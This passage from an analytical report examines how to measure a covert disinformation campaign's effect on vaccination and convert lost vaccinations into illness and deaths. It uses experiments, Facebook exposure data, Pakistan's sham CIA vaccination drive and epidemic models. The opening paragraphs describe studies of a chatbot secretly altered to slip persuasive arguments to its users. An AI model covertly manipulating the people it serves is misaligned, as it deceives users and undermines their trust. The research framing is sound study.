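Part of the gap between 0.07 and 0.36 probably comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas some participants had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving one was 0.14. That estimate is less reliable because people's choice of topics determined who was in this group, but it suggests that fading explains only part of the difference.

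The experiment imitates a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. A fake persona in a parents' group could bring up vaccines itself, so it would not depend on someone else mentioning them. But it would have to attract readers, whereas these participants were already using the chatbot. Persuasion was probably also easier because the subject was basic income, on which few Americans have firm views. People may also lack firm views on a newly announced vaccine, but many have held their views on the measles vaccine for years.

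Even paid participants sometimes drop out. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, about 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot opened the survey but left without answering the main question, compared with about 3% of those assigned to the official material or no message. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and they acknowledge that this is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Someone who scrolls past a message after two seconds gets almost none of the information that made the AI persuasive.

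Most of these experiments also let participants hear only one side, whereas a parent can ask a nurse, a sister or another chatbot. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues found that when 149 university students used ChatGPT to check information about flu vaccination and climate change, it consistently explained why inaccurate claims were wrong. The corrections that Costello and colleagues gave their participants left belief lower than at the start. But few targets of a covert campaign will learn immediately that an AI has misled them, as those participants did.

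Distrust of the source may protect people less than one would hope. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in that group and by 10.9 among those who had not been told, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that labelling misinformation as AI-generated does not reliably make people think it less accurate. Learning that a hostile government sent a message might matter much more than learning that a machine wrote it, but these experiments did not test that, and covert campaigns use fake personas to hide who is behind them.

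## How can a campaign's effect on vaccination be measured?

A campaign's effect on vaccination is the difference between the number of people who got vaccinated and the number who would have done so without it. Health departments can count the first number, but researchers have to estimate the second, called the counterfactual, from people, places or periods that the campaign did not reach.

Coverage figures alone can make a campaign look more or less effective than it was. In the Philippines, coverage rose steeply soon after the Pentagon's campaign because doses arrived, so the rise does not show that the campaign was harmless. Infant vaccination fell worldwide in 2020, which WHO links to disrupted services, but the fall would have looked like a success to anyone running a campaign against childhood vaccines that year.

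One approach is to build the estimate up from its parts:

*lost vaccinations = people eligible × share reached × change in intention × share of that change that becomes behaviour*

Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a vaccine and 300 of them see a campaign's messages. If the messages cause a 10-percentage-point drop in the share of those 300 who intend to get vaccinated, 30 fewer people intend to do so. If half of those 30 then miss a vaccination they would otherwise have had, the campaign has prevented 15 vaccinations.

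Each part of the estimate is easy to overstate. The share of people reached should exclude those who would have seen the same story without the campaign, for example in their newspaper. The change in intention is an average over everyone reached, including people who would have refused the vaccine regardless. And not everyone who intends to refuse a vaccine does so.

### Experiments on intention

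Experiments are best at measuring changes in people's intention to get vaccinated. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, asked about 8,000 people in Britain and the United States whether they would accept a COVID-19 vaccine. They randomly assigned most of them to see five social media posts containing misinformation and the rest to see factual posts, then asked again. In both countries, the misinformation lowered the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine by about 6 percentage points compared with the factual posts.

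Participants were assigned posts at random, so differences in education, politics or health are unlikely to explain the gap. The 6-point figure is harder to apply to a real campaign. As in the chatbot experiments, the researchers had people's attention and measured the effect immediately. They also measured it in September 2020, before the public could book an appointment. The 6 points include people who moved from "definitely" to "probably", many of whom would still have got vaccinated when invited.

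The choice of comparison group also affects the result. If the factual posts made some people keener on vaccination, part of the gap between the groups reflects that benefit rather than harm from the misinformation. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* was designed to account for this problem. It recruited unvaccinated people in six mainly English-speaking countries and compared a false story that made the vaccine look bad with a false story that made it look good and with neutral stories. Neutral stories are closer to what people would have read without a campaign. But the experiment took place in June 2021, when many of the people most eager for a vaccine already had one, so its participants were probably more reluctant than those in the trial by Loomba and colleagues.

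*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes the decline in that trial as small. It is small for any one reader, but 6% of a country's adults is a lot of people if most of the country sees such posts and the change lasts. Few researchers have checked whether people who saw such posts later got vaccinated. Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue in *Behavioural interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy driven by misinformation on social media* that this misinformation strongly affects behaviour, though they call the evidence on ways to reduce that effect limited.

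### Adding what people actually saw

An experiment cannot show how many people a message reaches outside the laboratory. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes a study by Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand that combined experiments with Facebook's records of what its users saw. The study covered 13,206 links about vaccines and about 233 million American users.

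According to CIDRAP (2024), an infectious-disease research centre, the researchers first measured how headlines from 130 news stories about vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of all 13,206 links, then weighted each link's effect by its views between January and March 2021.

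False claims about the vaccine, such as the story that it contained microchips, lowered intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points among those who saw them. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. Unflagged stories that made vaccines look dangerous received hundreds of millions of views. Averaged over all users, the flagged links lowered intention by 0.05 points and the unflagged stories by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

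According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged stories were less persuasive than the flagged ones, so their greater effect came from their larger audience. One *Chicago Tribune* article reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that health officials were investigating. More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook, over a fifth of the platform's US users. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of a story's harm was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health.

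Russian and Chinese outlets spread stories of this kind when they repeated real reports of deaths after vaccination. A state might therefore prevent more vaccinations in a rival country by bringing a true but frightening story to a larger audience than by inventing one. Mainstream newspapers published many of the stories behind the 2.28 points without any foreign help, so that figure does not measure the effect of state campaigns. To attribute part of the harm to a sponsor, researchers would need to know how many people saw a story only because the sponsor's accounts had shared it.

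The estimate also depends on several assumptions. The researchers measured the effects of 130 headlines and predicted those of thousands more. Seeing ten frightening headlines may not do ten times the harm of seeing one. Velez and colleagues found that extra exposure to a covert chatbot's arguments did not seem to increase their effect. The flagged links may also have had few views partly because Facebook limited their spread, in which case the 46-fold gap is partly a result of successful moderation.

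Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives a rough estimate that the unflagged stories prevented about 3 million vaccinations. Multiplying 233 million users by 2.28 percentage points gives 5.3 million fewer people who intended to get vaccinated, so the estimate implies that vaccinations fell by a little over half as much as intentions did. That ratio is an assumption, since the study did not check who was vaccinated.

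### A worked example

The table describes a hypothetical campaign in a country where 10 million people are eligible for a new vaccine. The lower effect on intention, 2 points, is close to what Allen and colleagues measured for false claims, and the higher one, 6 points, is close to what Loomba and colleagues found.

| Share reached | Fall in intention among those reached | Share that becomes behaviour | Lost vaccinations |
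|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | Half | 20,000 |
| 20% | 2 points | All | 40,000 |
| 20% | 6 points | Half | 60,000 |
| 60% | 2 points | Half | 60,000 |
| 60% | 6 points | All | 360,000 |
| 0.24% | 2 points | Half | 240 |

The country's coverage would fall by 0.2 percentage points if the campaign left 20,000 people unvaccinated (the low estimate), and by 3.6 points if it left 360,000 unvaccinated (the high estimate). The high estimate is close to the maximum, because it assumes that everyone who stopped saying they would "definitely" get vaccinated stayed unvaccinated.

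Doubling any input to the formula doubles the result, so the most important input is the one we know least about, which is usually reach. The last row shows a campaign that reaches 24,000 people, about the number of accounts that followed at least one of Fazze's Instagram accounts. With the same assumptions about persuasion and behaviour, its estimated effect is about 1% of the low estimate, which assumes a reach of 20%. A frightening story in a major newspaper could reach that many people, but it would be remarkable for a network of fake accounts to do so. Going from 24,000 people to 60% of the eligible population multiplies the result by 250, whereas going from 2 points to 6 multiplies it by three.

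The formula assumes that people decide individually whether to vaccinate, which is not always true. The Conversation's *Misinformation on social media fuels vaccine hesitancy* describes how rumours about the polio vaccine led to a boycott in parts of Nigeria in 2003. During a boycott, even parents who never heard the rumour or didn't believe it may be unable to get their children vaccinated. A campaign that persuades a few officials or clerics could therefore prevent far more vaccinations than the size of its audience would suggest.

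### Comparing countries

Another approach compares recorded vaccination coverage in places with more and less disinformation. Steven Wilson and Charles Wiysonge did this for whole countries in *Social media and vaccine hesitancy* (2020). The association that Leonforte and colleagues reported, mentioned at the start in connection with biological warfare, comes from this analysis.

According to The Communication Initiative's *Social Media and Vaccine Hesitancy*, Wilson and Wiysonge compared countries' scores for foreign disinformation with their coverage of the ten most commonly reported vaccine doses in 166 countries between 2008 and 2018. They allowed for differences in access to vaccines, their affordability and public awareness of them. The disinformation scores came from the Digital Society Project, which asks experts to rate how often foreign governments spread false information on social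 media in each country, on a five-point scale from "never or almost never" to "extremely often".

Each step up the scale was associated with a drop in vaccination coverage of 2 percentage points a year, and of 12 points in total over the decade. The yearly figure cannot simply be added up, because ten annual losses of 2 points would total 20. Each step was also associated with 15% more negative tweets about vaccines in the median country.

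These figures are too large for disinformation alone to be a believable cause. The four steps from the bottom to the top of the scale would imply a difference of 48 points in a decade, and a loss that large would normally suggest war or a collapsing health service. The scale also covers false information on any subject, so a country could score highly because a neighbour lied about its elections, even if the neighbour never mentioned vaccines.

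Weak institutions could also explain part of the association, since they may both attract foreign campaigns and reduce coverage. Statistical controls can remove such influences only if someone has measured them. *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccination worldwide* had to leave out trust in government because most countries had no data on it. Wilson and Wiysonge's result is a reason to investigate disinformation further, but multiplying a country's score by 2 points would not give a sound estimate of its lost vaccinations.

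Surveys of individuals have a similar problem. Of the 36 studies that Leonforte and colleagues reviewed, 26 questioned people only once. In a Croatian survey, people who got their information from social networks had about a third of the odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19. In a much larger American survey, people who used the internet for health information had 52% higher odds of having had a flu vaccine. Both results may mainly reflect who chooses which source. People who already distrust doctors may turn to social networks, and people who take a close interest in their health may both search the internet and get a flu vaccine.

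Repeated measurements can at least show whether misinformation or hesitancy came first. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a study of US counties in early 2021, in which the amount of vaccine misinformation that residents shared on Twitter predicted changes in hesitancy two to six days later. This sequence makes it less likely that hesitancy simply produced the tweets. But a local event, such as a death after vaccination, could still explain both if people tweeted about it at once and its effect on hesitancy appeared in polls within the week.

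### Pakistan after the CIA's sham vaccination drive

A natural experiment is an event that exposes some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as random assignment would. The best one for studying vaccine distrust began with a real deception by a government. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measures how childhood vaccination in Pakistan changed after the public learned of the deception.

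In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to offer hepatitis B vaccinations in the city. The workers did not know the real purpose. US forces killed bin Laden that May, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and could now cite a real case of American intelligence using vaccinators. In June 2012 they issued a religious edict warning that polio workers might also be spies.

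In a 2021 working paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann separated the effect of these events from everything else happening in Pakistan. They used household survey data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose have it within three months of birth. Parents of children born in 2010 had therefore usually decided before the revelation, while parents of children born after July 2011 knew about it when they decided. The researchers then compared districts by the share of the vote that a coalition of Islamist parties had won in 2008, reasoning that parents in its strongholds would hear more of the Taliban's messages and be more likely to believe them.

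In this method, called difference-in-differences, the researchers calculate how much vaccination changed between older and younger children in districts with strong Islamist support, then subtract the change in districts with weak support. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national shortage, cancels out. So does any fixed difference between districts, such as in the number of clinics.

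For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the shares with a first dose against measles or against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT) each fell by 5.4 points. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support compared with those at the 10th. The researchers counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Only 42% of the children had a polio dose by this measure, so a fall of a few points is a large relative decline.

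Several checks support a causal interpretation. Before July 2011, vaccination had not been falling faster in the Islamist strongholds than elsewhere, and the number of vaccination drives did not change differently there afterwards. The Taliban's killings of vaccinators began only in July 2012, at the end of the period. Polio and DPT vaccination rates fell by about 3 percentage points more for girls than for boys. That gap fits the sterilisation rumour, which concerned girls in particular, better than a shortage of vaccinators, which would have affected both sexes.

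Separating the effect of the CIA's ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda is much harder. Mainstream media covered the ruse widely, yet vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources for their news. That suggests the propaganda caused much of the decline. But the survey of news habits dates from 2013, and the events may have changed whom people trusted by then. The propaganda might also have had far less effect if it had not drawn on a true story.

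The method also cannot measure the total loss. If parents in every district became more suspicious, that shared decline would cancel out in the comparison, as the effect of shortages does. The result is also hard to apply to a network of fake accounts, because clerics repeated the message in person for months to people who already trusted them, and its central fact was true. Even the high estimate in the worked example, a loss of 3.6 points, is smaller than the fall in Pakistan associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in Islamist support.

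### Spillover to other vaccines

Distrust spread from one vaccine to others. The sham drive used a hepatitis B vaccine and the rumours were mainly about polio, but measles and DPT vaccination fell by almost as many percentage points as polio vaccination. Of the three, measles vaccination fell the most relative to its usual rate.

In Pakistan, the effect on vaccination may have come more from distrust of health workers than from distrust of the vaccines. The same workers bring several vaccines to the door, so a mother who turns one away as a suspected spy also refuses the measles dose. The distrust extended beyond vaccination. In districts with more Islamist support, parents became less likely to consult a doctor or other formal health worker about a sick child, and the share of births with a traditional attendant rose by 3.8 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of support.

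Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Psychosocial and Social Security Risks Linked to Vaccine Misinformation in Romania* (Mărcău, Peptan and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which people exposed to misinformation had less confidence in both routine and COVID-19 vaccines. The lower confidence in routine vaccines could be spillover from distrust of COVID-19 vaccines, or it could reflect a general distrust of medicine that predates the pandemic. The decline in other vaccinations after the Philippine dengue vaccine scare is better evidence of spillover because it followed a particular event.

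An estimate that counts only the vaccine under attack can be too low if the campaign also reduces uptake of other vaccines. If the campaign in the worked example prevented 2,000 vaccinations with each of three other vaccines, in addition to the original 20,000, the total would be 26,000. The estimate can also be too high, because some people who refuse one brand accept another. If 8,000 of the 20,000 people took a rival brand the same week, the campaign would still reduce the first manufacturer's sales by the full amount but would leave only 12,000 people unvaccinated.

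### Delay and refusal

The formula doesn't distinguish a person who never gets vaccinated from one who does so three months late. Intention surveys don't separate the two clearly either, because people who say they won't get vaccinated may be describing only how they feel at the time.

People's intentions about vaccination can change greatly within months. *Economic Considerations in COVID‐19 Vaccine Hesitancy and Refusal* (Rawlings, Looi and Robson, 2022) cites a survey from late August 2021 in which about 12% of adults in New South Wales did not intend to be vaccinated against COVID-19. By the end of January 2022, 93.3% of Australians aged 16 and over had received two doses. If New South Wales was typical of the country, more than two-fifths of those who had not intended to be vaccinated were vaccinated within five months. An outbreak of the Delta variant and a lockdown that would end only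 at high vaccination rates probably changed more minds than any message did.

A campaign's measured effect depends on when researchers count vaccinations. If 20,000 people put off a vaccination by three months, researchers will find 20,000 missing vaccinations after one month and none after six. A better measure adds up the time people spend unprotected. Those 20,000 people lose 60,000 person-months of protection, the same as 5,000 people who stay unvaccinated for a year. The two groups may still face different risks, because three months during a wave of infections can be more dangerous than a year with few infections.

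In Pakistan the missed first doses look more like refusal than short delay. Before the revelation, the share of children with a polio dose rose quickly in the first three months of life and then levelled off, so parents who had not accepted the vaccine by then seldom accepted it soon afterwards. The decline eased among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators began to enlist religious leaders and carry religious rulings in favour of vaccines. These children's higher rates are not evidence that the older children who missed a first dose received one later.

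### Assessing a real campaign

Researchers could study a covert campaign in much the same way as the events in Pakistan if they knew where and when it ran. Suppose fake accounts attack a vaccine in the north of a country in March and in the south in May. Between March and May, coverage rises from 20% in both regions to 29% in the north and 32% in the south. The estimated effect is a loss of 3 percentage points in the north. Many other things could cause one such gap, including a late delivery of vaccine. Because the timing is staggered, researchers can also check whether the south falls behind by a similar amount after the accounts turn to it, which would make a coincidence much less likely.

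The researchers would also need to check whether coverage in the north was already falling before March. Sponsors may choose places where people are already uneasy about vaccines, and researchers who relied on a simple comparison would then attribute an earlier decline to the campaign.

Researchers can also compare uptake of the attacked brand with uptake of a brand the campaign did not attack. The Pentagon, for example, attacked Sinovac but not Pfizer. If people in the north refuse the attacked brand but accept another at the same clinics, a general staff shortage or a fear of all vaccines cannot explain the difference. The gap between brands understates the harm if distrust spreads to the other brand, and overstates it if people switch to that brand. Researchers should therefore report total vaccinations as well as the gap.

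Platform records would help most with measuring a campaign's reach. Allen, Watts and Rand had view counts from Social Science One, a project that gives academics access to Facebook data. Guess, Nyhan and O'Keeffe (2020) linked surveys of seven large American samples to records of what the participants had viewed online. This method lets researchers compare each person's reading with their attitudes without relying on their memory of a post. If participants also agreed to share their vaccination records, researchers could trace every step from seeing a message to missing a dose.

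Nobody appears to have combined all the data needed to measure a state campaign's effect on vaccination. Platforms delete fake accounts and seldom publish how many people saw each post, on which day and in which district. They cannot count how many people heard a story in conversation, and if a sponsor runs a chatbot on its own computers, only the sponsor has the transcripts. Researchers also need the date, place and brand of each vaccination, along with the doses in stock, to tell whether people stayed away or the clinic ran out of vaccine. The sponsor's schedule and target list would be more useful than any of these, but such documents usually become public years later, if at all.

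Even with good records, researchers could miss a small effect. Suppose they compare 50 districts that a campaign reached with 50 that it did not, and that changes in coverage normally vary between districts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically shifts the result, is then 5 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 1 point. They could not reliably tell an effect smaller than about 2 points from zero. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann had 110 districts and a standard error of 2 points for polio, which was precise enough to detect an effect of nearly 6 points. The low estimate in the worked example would be too small to detect, because even if all 20,000 lost vaccinations fell in half of the country, coverage there would drop by only 0.4 points.

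## How can lost vaccinations be converted into illness and deaths?

A lost vaccination directly harms the person who stays unvaccinated by making them more likely to fall ill or die. It can also indirectly harm the people that person infects, and everyone they infect in turn. Researchers can estimate the direct harm by multiplying a few numbers together, but they need a model of how the disease spreads to estimate the indirect harm.

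### Deaths among the unvaccinated

The formula for direct harm is:

*deaths = lost vaccinations × share infected × infection fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness against death*

The infection fatality rate here is the share of infected unvaccinated people who die. Vaccine effectiveness against death is the proportion by which vaccination lowers the risk of dying. The formula includes it because some people would have died even if they had been vaccinated.

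Suppose that 30% of the people who missed a vaccination catch the disease, 0.5% of those infected die, and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. At the low estimate of 20,000 lost vaccinations for the hypothetical campaign described earlier, 6,000 people catch the disease and 30 die, and vaccination would have saved 27 of them. The high estimate of 360,000 lost vaccinations gives 486 preventable deaths. A campaign with the reach of Fazze's Instagram accounts, which led to 240 lost vaccinations in the same example, gives an average of 0.3 preventable deaths, or roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one.

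These results depend heavily on age. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 90% of the deaths prevented by the vaccines were among people aged 60 or over. The table applies the formula to the fatality rates the paper uses for unvaccinated people before the milder Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Each row assumes that all 20,000 lost vaccinations are in one age group, and keeps the 30% and 90% from the example.

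| Age group | Infection fatality rate | Deaths from 20,000 lost vaccinations |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.002% | 0.1 |
| 30–39 | 0.011% | 0.6 |
| 40–49 | 0.035% | 2 |
| 50–59 | 0.123% | 7 |
| 60–69 | 0.506% | 27 |
| 70 and over, living at home | 1.8% | 97 |
| 70 and over, in care homes | 12% | 648 |

The 0.5% in the example is the rate for people in their sixties. The same figures average about 0.28% for all the world's adults aged 20 and over, which would give 15 deaths instead of 27. An estimate that ignores the ages of the people who refused vaccination can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A campaign on a social media platform with mostly young users would therefore cause few direct deaths, unless those users passed their doubts on to older relatives.

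*The economic burden of COVID-19 undervaccination* (Kerr, Madia and colleagues, 2026) used Scottish health records to estimate how many people would have died or gone to hospital between June and September 2022 if everyone had received every recommended dose. Among people aged 75 and over, there were 381 deaths, compared with an estimated 281 under full vaccination. Among those aged 16 to 74, there were 130 deaths, compared with an estimated 127, although roughly ten times as many people in this group were behind on their doses. The missed doses were associated with about 270 extra hospital admissions in each group, so counting only deaths would leave out nearly all the harm to younger people.

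The figure of 100 extra deaths among the oldest may be too high. People aged 75 and over who had missed one dose were almost four times as likely to die of COVID-19 as those who had missed none, but those who had missed all four were only about one and a half times as likely. The vaccine's protection alone would hardly produce that pattern, but it could arise if some people were already too frail to receive their last booster. Kerr and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than definitive causal effects.

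The share infected also has to be measured over the period that people spend unprotected. If the 20,000 people delay vaccination by three months and 5% of them catch the disease in that time, the formula gives 4.5 deaths. If a wave infects 20% of them during the delay, the result is 18 deaths.

### How one refusal affects other people

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 3 and two-thirds of the population is immune, each case infects only one other person on average. This level of immunity is the epidemic threshold, and outbreaks die out above it.

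Above the threshold, the final-size equation gives the share of the population that catches the disease by the end of the epidemic:

*a = s(1 − exp(−R0·a))*

Here *a* is the share of the whole population infected and *s* is the share that vaccination has left susceptible. If *v* is coverage and *E* is the vaccine's effectiveness against infection, *s* = 1 − *vE*. The term exp(−R0·*a*) is a susceptible person's chance of escaping infection. Over the whole epidemic, each person has on average R0·*a* contacts with infected people that are close enough to pass on the disease, and if those contacts happen at random, exp(−R0·*a*) is the chance of having none. Because *a* appears on both sides, one solves the equation by guessing *a* and repeating the calculation with each new answer until the answer stops changing.

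The next table uses an R0 of 3 and a vaccine that prevents 80% of infections. The threshold is then at 83.3% coverage.

| Coverage | People infected by each early case | Share of population infected |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.98 | No large epidemic |
| 82% | 1.03 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 5.2% |
| 78% | 1.13 | 8.2% |
| 60% | 1.56 | 32.2% |
| 58% | 1.61 | 34.6% |

A fall in coverage from 80% to 78% enlarges the epidemic by more than half, while a fall from 60% to 58% enlarges it by only about 7%. Harm rises steeply near the threshold because infections compound. Over 20 rounds of infection, the number of new cases grows almost fivefold if each case infects 1.08 others, and about elevenfold if each infects 1.13. Far below the threshold, the epidemic reaches most susceptible people anyway, so a few more lost vaccinations change less.

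In a country of 10 million people, the fall in coverage from 80% to 78% means 200,000 fewer vaccinations and about 300,000 more infections. Only about 23,000 of those infections would have occurred if the epidemic had otherwise stayed the same size. The rest occur because the epidemic grows, and many are among people who were vaccinated but not protected.

If the vaccine prevents 80% of infections and 90% of deaths, vaccinated people who still catch the disease are half as likely to die as unvaccinated people who catch it. Under the same assumptions as before, and with a fatality rate of 0.5% for the unvaccinated, the fall in coverage leads to about 1,230 extra deaths. The direct formula gives only about 130 of these, because it uses the 14% risk of infection that unvaccinated people face in the smaller epidemic. A direct estimate can therefore miss most of the harm when a country is close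 to the threshold.

### When the equation fits, and when it does not

The equation suits diseases whose vaccines give lasting protection. Suppose a disease as contagious as measles has an R0 of 15 and a vaccine that permanently prevents 97% of infections. Herd immunity then requires about 96% coverage, and a fall in coverage from 95% to 93% raises the share of the population infected from 2.2% to 5.5%. If a campaign against a COVID-19 vaccine also made parents distrust the measles vaccine, much of its damage could come from additional measles cases.

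Protection against catching COVID-19 fades quickly, so the indirect effect is smaller. If effectiveness against infection in the example drops from 80% to 30%, the same fall in coverage raises the share infected from 65.3% to 66.0%, or about 76,000 extra infections instead of 300,000. Most people catch the disease whether or not their neighbours are vaccinated. The vaccine can still save lives. Ioannidis and colleagues describe the protection against infection as modest but assume that vaccination prevented 50% of deaths in the Omicron period. The direct formula is therefore probably the better guide for COVID-19 from 2022 onwards.

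The equation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But people who refuse vaccines often live near each other, as in the Pakistani districts where the Taliban's message had the most influence. An outbreak can therefore spread in one district even when national coverage is above the threshold.

The equation also assumes that nobody has immunity from an earlier infection. If a quarter of the people in the example had already recovered and become immune, there would be no large epidemic at either 80% or 78% coverage. The equation ignores changes in behaviour too, such as people staying at home and governments closing schools when hospitals fill up. It is more useful for identifying when a small loss of coverage is dangerous than for forecasting.

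### Estimates of the harm from misinformation

The best-known national estimate comes from the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023). Its expert panel built a week-by-week simulation of Canadians aged 12 and over from March to November 2021 and matched it to real vaccinations, cases and deaths. The panel then reran the simulation assuming that everyone who believed COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated would have accepted a vaccine as soon as one was available. In a survey, 34% of people who were reluctant to be vaccinated and 73% of those who refused held this belief.

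In the second simulation, about 2.35 million more people got vaccinated. There were 198,000 fewer cases, 13,000 fewer hospital admissions and 2,800 fewer deaths, and hospitals spent about 300 million Canadian dollars less. That is about one death for every 840 people who missed or delayed a vaccination. The worked example, which assumes 30%, 0.5% and 90%, gives one death for every 740, so its assumptions are at least realistic for a country like Canada in 2021.

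Much of the harm came from delay, because older people who waited were still unprotected when the autumn wave arrived. When the panel assumed that every Canadian would accept the vaccine, 4.3 million more people got vaccinated, nearly twice the increase in the first scenario, but deaths prevented rose only from 2,800 to 3,000. When the people most at risk were vaccinated seems to have mattered more than how many people were vaccinated in total.

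The panel's estimate of 2,800 could be too high or too low. The panel assumed that believing COVID-19 is exaggerated caused people to refuse vaccination. But some people who already disliked vaccines may have adopted that belief to justify refusing, and correcting it would not have changed their decision. If so, the estimate is too high. It could be too low because the panel kept each unvaccinated person's weekly risk of infection the same however many others were vaccinated, so its model leaves out indirect harm. The model also leaves out people whose treatment was postponed, such as a one-year-old in western Canada whose corrective eye surgery was delayed because hospitals were full of mostly unvaccinated patients.

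*Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) includes indirect harm by combining a model of how beliefs spread with a model of how disease spreads. The researchers used almost 26 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from 2021 to identify users who had shared articles from unreliable sources. Other users became "misinformed" in the model if they had retweeted at least a set number of these people, which the researchers varied from one to 20. They then placed misinformed and ordinary people in a simulated network of about 20 million Americans, with contacts based on mobile phone data, and let an infection spread for 100 days.

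When the model assumed that it took one misinformed contact to misinform a person, rather than 20, an additional 14% of the population caught the disease. That would be nearly 47 million Americans. The epidemic's peak was also six times as high and came about two weeks earlier.

DeVerna and colleagues present these figures as a bound based on extreme scenarios. They assumed that the chance of transmission at each contact was 100% for misinformed people and 1% for everyone else. By comparison, the Canadian panel cites national data from the summer of 2021 in which unvaccinated people were 12 times as likely to catch COVID-19 as vaccinated people. The hundredfold gap was meant to cover masks and social distancing as well as vaccination, so the 47 million infections cannot be attributed to lost vaccinations alone.

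The model is more useful for showing who is harmed by misinformation. In a simplified version, having misinformed people mix more with each other and less with everyone else protected people who followed health advice but could raise infections among the misinformed. Gavi's *How misinformation can fuel epidemics* describes another model, in which even small amounts of misinformation greatly increased the spread of disease. Both models are built on the assumption that misinformation makes people behave more riskily, so they aren't evidence that it does.

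### The dispute over lives saved

Another way to convert lost vaccinations into deaths is to start from estimates of how many deaths vaccines prevented. If a given number of doses saved a given number of lives, one can estimate how many lives a smaller number of missing doses would have saved. For COVID-19, however, published estimates of the deaths prevented differ enormously.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the disease's spread to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then ran it again without vaccines. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Because many countries record deaths poorly, they also used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, which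 raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

Ioannidis and colleagues instead applied essentially the direct formula above to each age group and added up the results. They estimated that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, including about 1.1 million before Omicron. Watson and colleagues studied a similar pre-Omicron period, and the lower of their two totals is about 13 times the 1.1 million estimate.

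Indirect protection explains little of this gap. Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of the 19.8 million (79%) to direct protection of the vaccinated. The teams differ more in what they assume would have happened without vaccines. In Watson's counterfactual, people mix as they did in reality, even in countries that reopened because their populations were vaccinated, so the virus spreads there with little to slow it. Without vaccines, many governments would probably have kept restrictions longer, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this.

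Ioannidis and colleagues assume that only 20% of people vaccinated before Omicron would otherwise have caught the virus in that period. They also use lower fatality rates and lower vaccine effectiveness against death than they think Watson's team did. Assuming 40% instead of 20% would raise their estimate of lives saved before Omicron to about 2.2 million, still far below the Watson team's 14.4 million.

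Other studies suggest that Ioannidis and colleagues' early total is too low. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, which is more than Ioannidis and colleagues find for the whole world. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines may have saved 235,000 lives* reports an estimate by US government researchers for American adults up to September 2021, based on hospital data, vaccine uptake and vaccine effectiveness. That is about a fifth of Ioannidis's early total for the whole world. These studies don't show that Watson's much higher figure is right, since the 12-country study also relies on a model of what would have happened without vaccines. The true number for the first year probably lies between Ioannidis's and Watson's estimates.

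The estimated number of deaths from the hypothetical campaign depends heavily on which study is used. If each of its 20,000 lost vaccinations means two missed doses, 40,000 doses are missed. Ioannidis and colleagues find one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, which gives about 7 deaths. Watson's estimate from excess deaths is about 36 deaths prevented for every 10,000 doses, which gives about 143. The 27 deaths from the worked example fall between them. All three figures assume that the missed doses would have prevented deaths at the average rate, but the true number depends on who missed them and when.

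### How the uncertainty multiplies

Each step of the calculation has a range of plausible values, and multiplying the steps together makes the range of the result wider. In the table, the lost vaccinations come from the hypothetical campaign, and the other ranges come from those Ioannidis and colleagues tested for the period before Omicron. The fatality rates are for people in their sixties.

| Step | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
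|---|---|---|---|
| Lost vaccinations | 20,000 | 360,000 | 18 |
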